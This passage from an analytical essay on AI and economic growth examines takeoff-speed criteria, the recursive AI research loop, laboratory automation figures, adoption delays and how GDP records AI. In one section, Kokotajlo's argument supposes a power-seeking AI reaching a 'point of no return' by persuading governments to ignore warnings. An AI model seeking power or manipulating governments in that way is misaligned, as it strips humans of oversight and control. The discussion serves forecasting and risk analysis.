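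In the simple sum, output narrowly misses the criterion, although it appears to pass easily in the yearly rows. From one row to the next, output first doubles in year 6, after more than tripling between years 1 and 5. But the first twelve-month doubling begins shortly after year 4, when AI output reaches 100. Over the next year, AI output rises to 300 and total output rises from 200 to 400. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1.2 and the total was 101.2, so output had grown by a factor of 1.98, just short of doubling. If human output had also grown by half a percent a year, total output would have narrowly met the criterion.

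Total output can therefore double over four years before it first doubles in one year only if AI output grows no more than about threefold a year. If AI output quadrupled every year, total output would rise by only 50 percent in the four years before the first one-year doubling. If AI output grew 2.5-fold a year, total output would nearly triple in those four years. AI that speeds up AI research makes the faster growth in AI output more likely.

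Weak links can move the result either way. If workers can move, they leave the tasks that AI does, and total output matches the simple sum until AI output reaches 100. After that, the tasks left to humans keep total output below 400, and it never doubles within a year. It still doubles within four years, so Christiano's criterion will be met whenever machines learn the remaining tasks. If workers can't move, total output stays below 200 and growth peaks at 19 percent. If AI then learned the other half of the tasks all at once, output would more than double within a year with no four-year doubling before it.

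### Precedents in world output

*Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (AI Impacts, 2020) examines estimates of gross world product since prehistory to see whether anything faster than a slow takeoff has happened. In a slow takeoff, generalized to any timescale, output doubles over 4n years or less before it first doubles over n years.

It found two exceptions. World output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. Output also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, apparently without any earlier doubling that took 24,000 years or less. The second exception fits the beginning of agriculture, but it rests on very sparse records. The industrial revolution is not an exception, because growth had been rising for long enough beforehand.

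A faster takeoff would therefore be rare, but it would have two precedents. Both are too old and too poorly measured to estimate a probability from, and the new technology did not help design its successor in either case.

### Decisive events before growth

Kokotajlo argues that the date to watch is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, rather than the date when growth speeds up. Some AI capabilities would cause this loss after a delay, and others would speed up growth after a different delay. Nobody has shown that the two sets of capabilities will arrive together, so he expects the dates to differ, quite possibly by years. He thinks the point of no return could come first, but he does not rule out the reverse.

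One reason is that an AGI that cost $10,000 an hour, as he imagines, would replace few workers, but a political faction that wanted a brilliant strategist might pay even a million dollars a day for a single system. An AI that seeks power might not need to win a war, since it would be enough to persuade governments to ignore the few people warning about it.

He also describes the mechanism at the start of this section, calling it a "sonic boom" in research tools. The first tools able to push growth above 3 percent take years to do so, and by then researchers have used them to build several better generations. In the extreme case he imagines, growth jumps from 3 percent to 300 percent without stopping at 30. The gap would then be positive and almost the same length for every threshold.

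Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850. Readers disputed this in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of his essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. One argued that growth of 0.14 percent a year was already high by historical standards, which would mean that the conquests and the acceleration overlapped. Kokotajlo replied that the commenter's figures seemed to be for population rather than output, and that he had chosen 1700 as the time when things first seemed to be "blowing up", after the point of no return. At such low growth rates, whether the conquests came before the acceleration depends on very uncertain estimates.

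A stronger objection is that there are many more ways to be useful than to take over the world, so some acceleration should come first. Kokotajlo answers that faster growth might require automating perhaps 30 percent of human tasks, and that by then AI could well have the skills for at least one route to a point of no return. But in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of human work and American growth is above 15 percent. If firms adopt AI as quickly as in that scenario, growth speeds up at about the same time as the danger arrives. His argument therefore holds only if firms adopt AI slowly, or if its skills develop in an order that does little for the economy. Firms can start using new software much faster than they could install steam engines, which weakens his argument, though reorganising work around it takes longer.

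Laws could also keep advances in AI research from speeding up economic growth. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, a short forum post, repeats the view that governments will keep AI from transforming fields such as housing and medicine. Very strong AI tools could then exist for years without making most people richer. Kokotajlo suggests the market value of the leading AI projects as a better indicator than GWP, because investors can react before the technology spreads.

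### The research feedback loop

How far research can run ahead of the economy depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next. The return to research, r, measures this. It is 1 if doubling a company's research effort eventually doubles the efficiency of its software. Once AI does all the research, more efficient software also means more researchers, because the same chips can run more copies. Each round of improvement is therefore faster than the last if r is above 1, and progress slows if r is below 1.

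Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months. They also calculate that if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as current systems, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands it employs now.

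Other limits would probably get in the way. Experiments use a lot of computing, and Chan and colleagues report that the limited data point to no explosion if the computing that experiments need grows in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether it does. A training run can also take three months or more, no matter how capable its designers are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that two teams that write the same paper achieve no more than one team would. A million AI researchers would therefore help only to the extent that they could each do a different useful part of the work.

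Competition might also change what the researchers work on. In the model of *Bridging Distant Ideas*, automating more research at first encourages firms to attempt radical inventions. But beyond a certain level of automation, rivals replace each invention so quickly that firms turn to small, safe improvements, and knowledge can grow more slowly.

### Explosive growth despite bottlenecks

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model feedback loops among several research sectors and between research and the wider economy. Better chips help software research, better software helps chip design, and higher output pays for more research. In their model, growth explodes if these loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

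The condition uses a matrix, a table of numbers showing how much a 1 percent increase in each technology or input raises the rate at which each of them improves. Growth speeds up by itself if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is above 1. For example, suppose that a 1 percent gain in software speeds up software progress by 0.8 percent and chip progress by 0.3 percent, while a 1 percent gain in chips speeds up software progress by 0.4 percent and chip progress by 0.5 percent. Progress in either technology alone would fade, since 0.8 and 0.5 are both below 1. But the dominant eigenvalue is 1.03, so progress in the two technologies together accelerates.

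In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and just 5 percent of other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Growth would pass any threshold in that time, so if AI that automates software research counts as AGI, the gap between AGI and faster growth would be at most six years. That is a big assumption, and a simple simulation can't show whether the feedback loops are that strong.

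They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if automation advances fast enough, which fits the earlier result that growth depends on the pace of automation. With σ at 0.3, automating 2 percent of the remaining research tasks each year raises research effort by about 3 percent a year, while automating 20 percent raises it by about 29 percent. Nobody knows whether research can be automated that fast because, as Chan and colleagues point out, there is no data on which research tasks will take longest to automate.

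### Whether the loop sustains itself

The most direct attempt to measure the loop is by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose lead author works at METR. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing. Their condition is

return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms > 1

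They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number. From past models, they estimate that tripling algorithmic efficiency, which takes about a year, adds roughly 7 points to the index. They put the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year. Progress can therefore sustain itself only if a 7-point gain triples research effort, an increase of about 15 percent per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make the company's research about 15 percent more productive.

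The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff have since reported that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent a point, but reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining but that the loop is getting stronger.

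Even 9 percent a point is probably too high. They think the fourfold figure overstates the gain, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2 to 4 percent a point. Labour is also only part of the cost of research. The paper cites an estimate that researchers account for a third of training costs. If the same share holds for research and other inputs stay the same, a fourfold gain for researchers raises total research effort by about 60 percent, or 3 percent a point.

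The threshold is also uncertain. Chan and colleagues cite a range for a closely related measure that goes up to 1.9. If the return to research were that high, the threshold would fall to about 8 percent, and the fourfold figure would already exceed it. An average over 16 points also obscures any recent increase, which would matter more for the next few years.

A loop too weak to sustain itself still brings AGI closer. If each point really adds 9 percent, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs. If the strengths stay constant, the model implies that a given growth in staff would eventually produce more than twice as much algorithmic progress as it would without the loop. Progress would still depend on companies adding people and chips, but AGI could arrive well before the date in a forecast that ignored AI's help.

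Several things could weaken the loop later. If two steps in training a model use equal amounts of computing and AI eliminates the computing needed for one, efficiency doubles once and then stops improving until AI speeds up the other. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Better algorithms may also need bigger training runs to be useful. In an extreme version, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the company buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues note, however, that companies may have developed algorithms suited to large runs only because they expected to have the chips.

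### Narrow and broad capabilities

The loop needs AI that is good at AI research, but not necessarily at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones if, for instance, progress in law or medicine depended on data that faster research can't supply. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, with the gains concentrated in software, mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the answer.

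Under the definition used here, a system that was superhuman at programming but mediocre at most office work would not be AGI. A narrow acceleration might therefore not bring AGI or growth any sooner, at least at first. But if the narrow system later discovered, say, a way for AI to learn new jobs from a few examples, AGI might follow within months, leaving hardly any time for intermediate systems to affect output.

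As in GATE, revenue from better AI pays for more chips, which connects the research loop to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues note that this loop can work inside a single company, whose revenue can grow quickly while GDP barely changes. Investors now fund much of the laboratories' spending because they expect future revenue, and research can run ahead of the economy as long as they keep doing so. If AGI needs far more computing than investors will fund, productivity may have to rise first to pay for it, which would make growth more likely to speed up before AGI. Basil Halperin, one of the paper's co-authors, calls this danger "running out of GDP".

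### What laboratories report

Most evidence on how much research AI already does comes from companies that sell AI. Chan et al. and Cunningham et al. both rely on such figures.

| Company | What it reports | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Approved code that AI wrote | Low single digits, January 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision | 1%, early 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
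| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day (2024 = 1) | 1 | About 8, second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic | Research decisions on which AI beat human researchers | 50%, models released in 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing spent on running coding models | At most 1%, about January 2026 | 100 times higher, July 2026 |

OpenAI published only the hundredfold increase, which implies a starting share of at most 1 percent because a share can't exceed 100 percent. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI also reports using AI in practically all parts of the company, and Google reports using it in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas. Those statements describe how widely staff use AI, not how much faster it makes them.

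The 26 percent figure is the closest to a measure of automation. If that share of the work took researchers no time and they moved to the rest, output per researcher would rise by a third with no substitution between tasks, and by about half with σ at 0.3. Both gains are near the bottom of the range in METR's survey and far below fourfold, though AI also helps with much of the remaining 74 percent. The share of code written by AI is a weaker guide, because writing code was only one step in research and perhaps not the slowest.

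The trend in the figures is more informative than their levels, since companies choose what to count and benefit from appearing to be ahead. Some results point the other way. GPT-6, for example, fails some of OpenAI's own research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Chan and colleagues nevertheless cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. In May 2026, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and one of Chan's co-authors, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor without help will exist by the end of 2028. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave 8 percent.

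To narrow this range, Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI models. They found no data on the share spent on running models, which largely determines how much a better model adds to research.

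## Delays between what AI can do and what firms produce

An AI system that can do a lawyer's work adds nothing to GDP until a law firm uses it for paying clients. GATE and Davidson's model largely leave out this stage. In a real economy, firms have to adopt the system and reorganise around it, manufacturers have to build the chips, robots and power stations it needs, and buyers have to want what it makes.

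*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), by the economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas, makes the fullest case that these delays will keep growth in single digits. Imas is also director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind. Moll and Imas accept that AI's abilities are exploding and will continue to, but they think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a reasonable baseline for advanced economies, though they don't call it a forecast.

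### The case for 4 to 5 percent

Moll and Imas advise people to decide first how much richer a country will be in 15 years, then work out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in that time grows by 4.7 percent a year, and one that grows tenfold grows by 16.6 percent. After a slow start, growth must be faster in later years to reach the same level. If growth stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, the economy would have to grow by 6.1 percent a year over the next ten to double by year 15.

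Their baseline is less cautious than it sounds, because fifteen years of growth at 4 to 5 percent would leave the economy 34 to 54 percent larger than growth at 2 percent would. With σ at 0.3, the earlier formula gives a similar gain of 48 percent if AI does all cognitive work and the displaced workers move to other tasks. The baseline is therefore compatible with AGI arriving and coming into full use within the period, provided that the capital stock adjusts little.

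Moll and Imas also concede that even a textbook growth model can produce double-digit growth once machines replace labour. They argue that such models depend on five assumptions, all of which have to hold:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever machines take over.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
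5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

If each of the five assumptions had an independent 80 percent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold would be about a third. But the assumptions are not independent, and growth could pass 10 percent for a few years even if the fifth does not hold.

### The bet

Moll has bet money on his view. Under the terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above its highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. A rebound from a recession therefore doesn't count. The philosopher William MacAskill put up $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, and three other people made bets at the same odds, for a total of $300,000 on both sides.

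At four-to-one odds, the fast-growth side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20 percent. That number is a poor estimate of what the five people believe, because money is worth less to a winner in a country that has just become much richer. People who take the fast-growth side for personal gain should therefore want a chance above 20 percent. MacAskill's winnings, though, would go to charity.

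The bet's threshold is also high. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, GDP grows 15.4 percent in the final year. With population growth of half a percent, that is about 14.8 percent per person, close enough to the threshold that the parties would wait for the government's third estimate. Moll could win even if AGI arrived in 2030 and growth passed 10 percent.

### Adoption and reorganisation

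Electricity and computers are the usual precedents for the first assumption. In a recent essay summarised by the business magazine Inc. Russia, Acemoglu notes that central power stations opened in New York and London in 1881, yet only half of factories and homes used electricity in the 1920s. Many factory owners at first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor, which saved little. The bigger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work.

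The gains from computers were also delayed. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, notes that American productivity growth took about another decade to pick up and puts the whole delay at 15 years.

| | Electricity | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | First central power stations, 1881 | Personal computers reach offices, about 1980 |
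| Productivity growth picks up | 1920s | Mid-1990s |
| Delay | About 40 years | About 15 years |
| American productivity growth before | Under 1% a year (manufacturing TFP, 1900s and 1910s) | About 1.5% a year (output per hour, 1973–1995) |
| American productivity growth after | About 5% a year (manufacturing TFP, 1920s) | Nearly 3% a year (output per hour, 1995–2004) |

The length of the delay depends on the starting point. Businesses first bought computers in the early 1950s, and counting from then gives a delay of more than 40 years, as with electricity. Neither technology brought national growth near 10 percent. Manufacturing was about a quarter of the American economy in the 1920s, so four extra percentage points of growth there added roughly one point to national growth.

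Acemoglu bases his forecast on these precedents. He expects firms to automate about a quarter of the exposed tasks within ten years, and at that pace automating half would take 24 years. He thinks AI could spread even more slowly than electricity because firms have to divide each job between people and models and then retrain the people. He has dictated to speech-recognition software since 1997, and although a recent version is advertised as 99 percent accurate, he still has to reread every letter because the remaining 1 percent can change the meaning of a sentence.

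AI differs from electricity in that most offices already have the computers and connections it needs. A general system can also do part of the reorganising, by writing the software that links it to a firm's records, drafting the new procedures and teaching them to staff. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* adds that millions of copies working in parallel could pool what they learn on the job and pick up missing skills much faster than people do. Messer, who runs an AI company, expects a delay of five to eight years and says his customers see fixes take effect in weeks. He has a commercial interest in predicting a short delay, and fixing one process is a much smaller change than redesigning a firm.

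*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) uses Danish records to follow firms that first used AI in 2023. Relative to firms that did not adopt AI, their employment was 6 percent below its previous trend after two years and 11 percent below it by late 2025. In the occupations most exposed to AI, the shortfall was 25 percent. The firms hired fewer people but did not lay off more, and the whole effect came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent workers.

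If AI took over the missing work, these small firms automated their exposed jobs at a rate of roughly 10 percent a year. With σ at 0.3, a whole economy would have to automate only 7 percent of its remaining tasks a year to grow by 10 percent. But some of these firms may have produced less instead, and larger firms showed no such effect. Denmark's total employment has barely changed. Economists who briefed Kevin Warsh of the US Federal Reserve described American use of AI as "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026).

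The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that any laboratory achievement could change this suddenly. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argues that no such milestone would put everyone out of work at once. He allows that his general framework might fail after a discontinuity such as AI that improves itself. Much of the disagreement about the first assumption is about this exception, because a system as adaptable as a good new employee would require firms to reorganise far less than today's systems do.

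### Robots, chips and power

A limited supply of computing hardware can hold back automation even when firms are eager to automate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI could run about 7 million digital workers, hundreds of times fewer than the world's human workers. Matching a tenth of the world's workforce would take fifty times as many. Reaching that number would take under four years if more chips and better software together tripled the number of digital workers every year, and under six if they doubled it.

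Robots would take longer because so few exist. Factories worldwide install roughly half a million industrial robots a year. Suppose a robot able to do general physical work went on sale tomorrow, and each one did the work of three people by running day and night. If manufacturers started at half a million a year and doubled output annually, they would need about eight years to build enough robots to replace a tenth of the world's workforce, or about six if output tripled each year.

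Limits on power and materials add to the delay. The economist Ian Goldin warns in The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) that data centres could push up electricity prices, and with them inflation and interest rates. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* quotes the historian Ian Morris, who says a century of growth at 3.5 percent, which multiplies output by about 30, would exhaust the resources the world now uses. At 30 percent growth, the same increase would take 13 years, leaving far less time to find substitutes.

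The best argument that slow construction would lower growth only a little comes from a model by Erdil and Besiroglu, in which AI can fully replace workers and investors buy both machines and digital workers. They estimate that the computing equivalent of one human brain costs about $15,000. At that price, growth in the model exceeds 30 percent a year if the economy saves at least a fifth of its output, as many rich countries have done. They report that growth falls only slightly when investment takes a few years to become working equipment.

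In the model, growth that would be 30 percent with no delay falls to about 24 percent when investment takes an average of one year to become productive, and to about 19 percent when it takes three. It would take a delay of around 20 years to bring growth down to 10 percent. Construction delays alone therefore don't prevent double-digit growth once AI can replace workers completely, but the model leaves out weak links and the time firms need to adopt AI.

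### What buyers want

The second assumption fails if people spend their gains on things that machines don't make. Measured GDP growth is roughly the average growth of each part of the economy, weighted by its share of spending. If half of spending goes to automated goods and output of everything else doesn't grow, automated output must grow by 20 percent a year for GDP to grow by 10 percent. If the automated share of spending falls to a fifth, automated output must grow by 50 percent a year.

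In a version of this argument, Goldin counts manufacturing, law and banking as about 20 percent of the American and British economies, and says that doubling their productivity would raise total output by only 20 percent. Spread over ten years, that adds 1.8 percentage points a year to growth. If the elasticity of substitution between these sectors and the rest of the economy (σ) is 0.3, the static formula gives a total gain of only 8 percent. But his list leaves out much of the economy's cognitive work, which exists in almost every industry and makes up a third of GDP under Jones and Tonetti's assumptions.

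Moll and Imas argue that messy jobs, relational goods and scarce physical inputs could draw spending away. The term "messy jobs" comes from Luis Garicano and his co-authors, who argue in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* that a job can survive when AI does most of its tasks. Relational goods are those that people value partly because a human provides them, such as live performances. In *What will be scarce?*, an essay on these goods, Imas compares the shift he expects with the one that moved 40 percent of American workers off farms.

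Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Imas and the economist Phil Trammell, doubts that services of this kind can become a large part of the economy. In *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, he describes a machine economy that builds factories and does research without human workers. If its owners kept reinvesting its earnings, GDP could grow fast however people spent their own incomes. Such an economy would require robots as well as AGI, so the second assumption is more likely to fail in the years just after AGI than later.

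The third assumption is that people will have enough income to buy the extra output. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas imagines an island with 100 workers and 10 owners of capital, where everybody lives on fish and coconuts. If machines replace the workers and wages collapse, there may not be enough buyers for the extra food. Firms that expect weak sales may then stop investing, and output could fall.

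Firms could still cause such a slump by automating. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows that a firm keeps the whole saving from replacing its workers but bears only part of the resulting loss of demand, about a tenth in a market of ten equal firms. Each firm therefore automates more than is good for firms as a group, and stronger competition can make this worse. The same incentive speeds up adoption, so the model supports the first assumption but weakens the third.

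A lasting collapse in demand seems unlikely, because owners can spend their profits or invest them in more machines, and governments can give people money to spend. Imas himself argues in the interview with Patel that demand should hold up. A temporary shortfall is more plausible, particularly if layoffs come several years before new jobs and government help, and it would delay the first year of fast growth.

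### Cyberattacks and research

Jones argues that weak links delay the gains from AI but may bring its dangers forward, since damage to one link can disable the whole chain. His examples are attacks on the financial system and on a virology lab. To keep slowing growth, however, the damage has to keep rising. If cyberattacks destroyed 3 percent of output every year, GDP would be 3 percent lower but would grow as fast as before. Only a catastrophe or a steep yearly increase in losses would keep growth from passing 10 percent a year. Fear of attacks may slow growth more, because banks and hospitals worried about security will adopt AI later.

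The fifth assumption is the least necessary for a short burst of growth, since the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario includes such a burst with almost no contribution from faster research. Explosive research would matter for growth that lasts beyond the burst, but research can also face delays. Although software research doesn't require clinical trials, drug research does. In *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Garicano tells Mounk that AI could invent any number of cancer drugs and each would still have to pass years of clinical trials and regulatory approval.

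### The delay in years

These cases allow rough estimates for a rich country, counted from the moment AI can do the work at a price firms would pay.

| Step | Cognitive work | Physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Firms adopt AI and reorganise | 3–10 years | 5–15 years |
| Manufacturers build robots and other equipment | 0–2 years | 6–10 years |
| Suppliers add chips and power | 2–5 years | 2–5 years |
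| Buyers shift their spending | Mainly lowers growth | Mainly lowers growth |
| All steps, allowing for overlap | 4–10 years | 8–20 years |

The ranges are judgements. The upper ends assume that AI spreads somewhat faster than computers did. The lower ends assume that AI does much of the work of adoption, though customers, courts and regulators would still need time to trust it. The steps overlap because firms can reorganise while suppliers build.

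Some firms adopt AI earlier than the average delay suggests, and growth can pass a low threshold when a fifth of firms use a system well, years before the typical firm does. In Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Timothy Taylor expects the effects to take a few decades. If the 19 percent static gain from free cognitive work took 25 years to arrive, it would add only 0.7 points a year to growth, too little to cross any threshold of interest.

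### What a delay does to the gap

A delay in adopting AI postpones growth but barely affects when AGI arrives, because AI research can run ahead of the economy. The conversion gap is the adoption delay minus the lead. The lead is the time between the first AI able to push growth past the threshold and AGI. A five-year delay adds five years to the gap however fast AI progresses. Faster progress shortens the lead, so the same delay is more likely to make the gap positive, meaning that growth speeds up after AGI.

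Suppose, for example, that AI can do 20 percent of cognitive work at the start of 2027, and that this share rises in five steps to 30, 45, 65, 85 and then 100 percent. Each step takes one year on the fast path and four years on the slow path, so the full transitions take 5 and 20 years. The two paths to full automation in a paper by Korinek and Suh, which *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) summarises, take the same lengths of time.

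The example uses the same shares of GDP as the earlier ones, with σ at 0.3 and trend growth at 2 percent. Displaced workers move to other tasks in both cases. The capital stock keeps pace with output on the slow path but has no time to on the fast one. The example ignores any gains from AI's first 20 percent.

| | Slow AI progress | Fast AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | 2047 | 2032 |
| Peak annual growth | 8.0% | 10.5% |
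| Growth passes 5%, no delay | 2031 (gap −16) | 2027 (gap −5) |
| Growth passes 5%, five-year delay | 2036 (gap −11) | 2032 (gap 0) |
| Growth passes 10%, no delay | Never in this period | 2029 (gap −3) |
| Growth passes 10%, five-year delay | Never in this period | 2034 (gap +2) |

On the slow path, growth passes 5 percent long before AGI even with the delay, but cognitive automation alone never raises it to 10 percent. On the fast path, the delay means that growth no longer passes 5 percent before AGI, and that it passes 10 percent after AGI instead of before.

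The example shifts every date by five years without changing the shape of the transition. Real adoption would probably also be more gradual than AI progress. If firms on the fast path took ten years to adopt five years of AI advances, growth would pass 5 percent in 2034, two years after AGI, and peak at 6.2 percent. Goldin gives a reason to expect gradual adoption in *Del auge de la IA al colapso económico*, the Spanish version of his column. He writes that the faster AI advances, the faster countries must renew their power grids, business practices and schools, and that British and American investment rates are flat or falling.

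AGI could itself shorten the delay. On the fast path, it arrives in 2032, when firms are only beginning to use the systems of 2027, and it could help them adopt the systems built since then in much less than five years. Growth would then rise faster than in the table and pass 10 percent sooner after AGI. This would limit the size of a positive gap for cognitive work, but less so for work that has to wait for robots.

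Slow adoption can also delay AGI a little, because it leaves AI companies with less money for larger training runs. If a five-year delay in adoption pushed AGI back by one year, the gap would widen by four years instead of five.

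## What GDP records and what it shows by late 2026

Even after firms start using AI, growth counts as passing a threshold only when official statistics record it. Those statistics can record an acceleration late, in the wrong years or not at all. They can also show one early, because building data centres raises GDP before AI does much useful work.

### Falling prices

Real GDP combines products, from haircuts to software, by weighting each according to how much buyers spend on it. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which produces the American figures, keeps updating the weights, so a product whose price collapses soon counts for little unless people buy far more of it.

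Suppose an economy has two halves of equal value, and over ten years machines raise the output of one half tenfold while the other half's output stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.3, total output rises by 450 percent at the first year's prices. At the last year's prices it rises by only 0.4 percent, because the goods that became plentiful are by then almost worthless. The BEA's method, which also uses the prices of the years in between, gives total growth of about 34 percent, or 3 percent a year.

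The 34 percent is a reasonable measure of how much better off people are, since they still lack whatever the other half makes, but it is a poor measure of how much technology has changed. A century of steady GDP growth doesn't show that technology improved steadily, because GDP's weights kept shifting towards whatever had improved least. Task-based models already include this shift, which is the Baumol effect, so a forecaster who takes a growth rate from one of them shouldn't subtract anything more for falling prices.

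### Free and new products

GDP mostly counts what people pay. If a family replaces a $50 lesson with a free chatbot and spends the $50 on a restaurant meal, GDP stays the same, though the family now gets both tutoring and a meal. Statisticians also can't track a new product's price until it goes on sale, so they miss the benefit of its introduction.

In the Federal Reserve note *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point to a related problem in services, where statisticians often infer output from revenue. Suppose a law firm drafts 1,000 contracts at $1,000 each, then uses AI to halve its price. If the official price index follows lawyers' hourly rates, which haven't changed, the firm's measured output falls by half, although it still drafts 1,000 contracts.

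New products could keep measured growth low even after full automation, although full automation speeds up GDP growth in standard growth models. Trammell (2025) shows how in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*. Machines might make rapidly growing quantities of every product that exists today, while the same wave of invention creates new products whose output grows slowly. If people spend most of their money on the new products, GDP grows at about the same pace as the output of those products.

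In a hypothetical economy, output of all the old products grows by 30 percent a year. Automated laboratories also invent a treatment that adds ten healthy years to a person's life, but they can supply only 3 percent more of it each year. If people spend half their income on the treatment, GDP grows by 16.5 percent. If they spend nine tenths on it, GDP grows by 5.7 percent, so growth stays below 10 percent even though people's lives have changed radically.

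This result requires people to tire of the old products and badly want a new one whose makers can't expand quickly even with unlimited machines. Those conditions may not hold, but the advances that allow full automation would also bring many inventions, so new products with unusual growth rates are likely to appear at just that time. Their output could grow slowly or quickly, which is why Trammell calls the effect ambiguous. His argument makes it less certain that full automation would produce explosive growth in the statistics, but it is not a reason to expect slow growth.

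### The productivity J-curve

Firms that adopt AI also have to redesign their work and train their staff. Statisticians count the hours spent on this but mostly don't count the result as output, so measured productivity falls at first. Later, the new way of working raises output with no matching rise in measured inputs, so measured productivity grows faster than actual productivity. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve in a 2021 paper.

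In the example below, trend growth is 2 percent. Firms gradually move workers into reorganisation and then move them back. Each dollar of reorganisation raises output by 20 cents a year, starting the following year.

| Year | Reorganisation work (share of GDP) | Measured growth | Growth if statisticians counted the reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 2% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
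| 3 | 3% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 3% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 2% | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 1% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| 7 | 0% | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| 8 | 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Measured growth is one percentage point too low for three years and one percentage point too high for another three. It passes 3 percent in year 5, though growth under the more complete measure never exceeds 3 percent.

The J-curve can hide a small acceleration but not a large one. Reorganisation work would have to increase by 1 percent of GDP every year to hide one extra point of growth, and by 8 percent of GDP every year to hide growth of 10 percent behind a measured 2 percent. At the higher rate, firms would soon have nobody left to serve customers. The J-curve also overlaps with the adoption delays in the previous section, since both come from firms reorganising, so a forecaster shouldn't add a full allowance for each.

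### Data centres

GDP counts a data centre as investment when a company builds it, whether or not anyone uses it. But a country's GDP covers only production inside its borders, so statisticians subtract imports. If an American company spends $40 billion on a building and its power supply and fills it with $60 billion of chips from Taiwan, American GDP rises by $40 billion and Taiwan's by $60 billion. World GDP rises by $100 billion, so the AI building boom shows up more fully in world growth than in American growth.

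Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) calculates that in the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers and software added about as much to American growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. The calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which is mostly domestic. Soto and colleagues include construction and find that AI-related spending added noticeably to growth between early 2025 and early 2026, though the amount varied widely from quarter to quarter.

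Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If companies spent the same amount on data centres every year, that spending would add nothing to growth, even if it were several percent of GDP. The boom therefore can't keep growth high for long unless the data centres do useful work.

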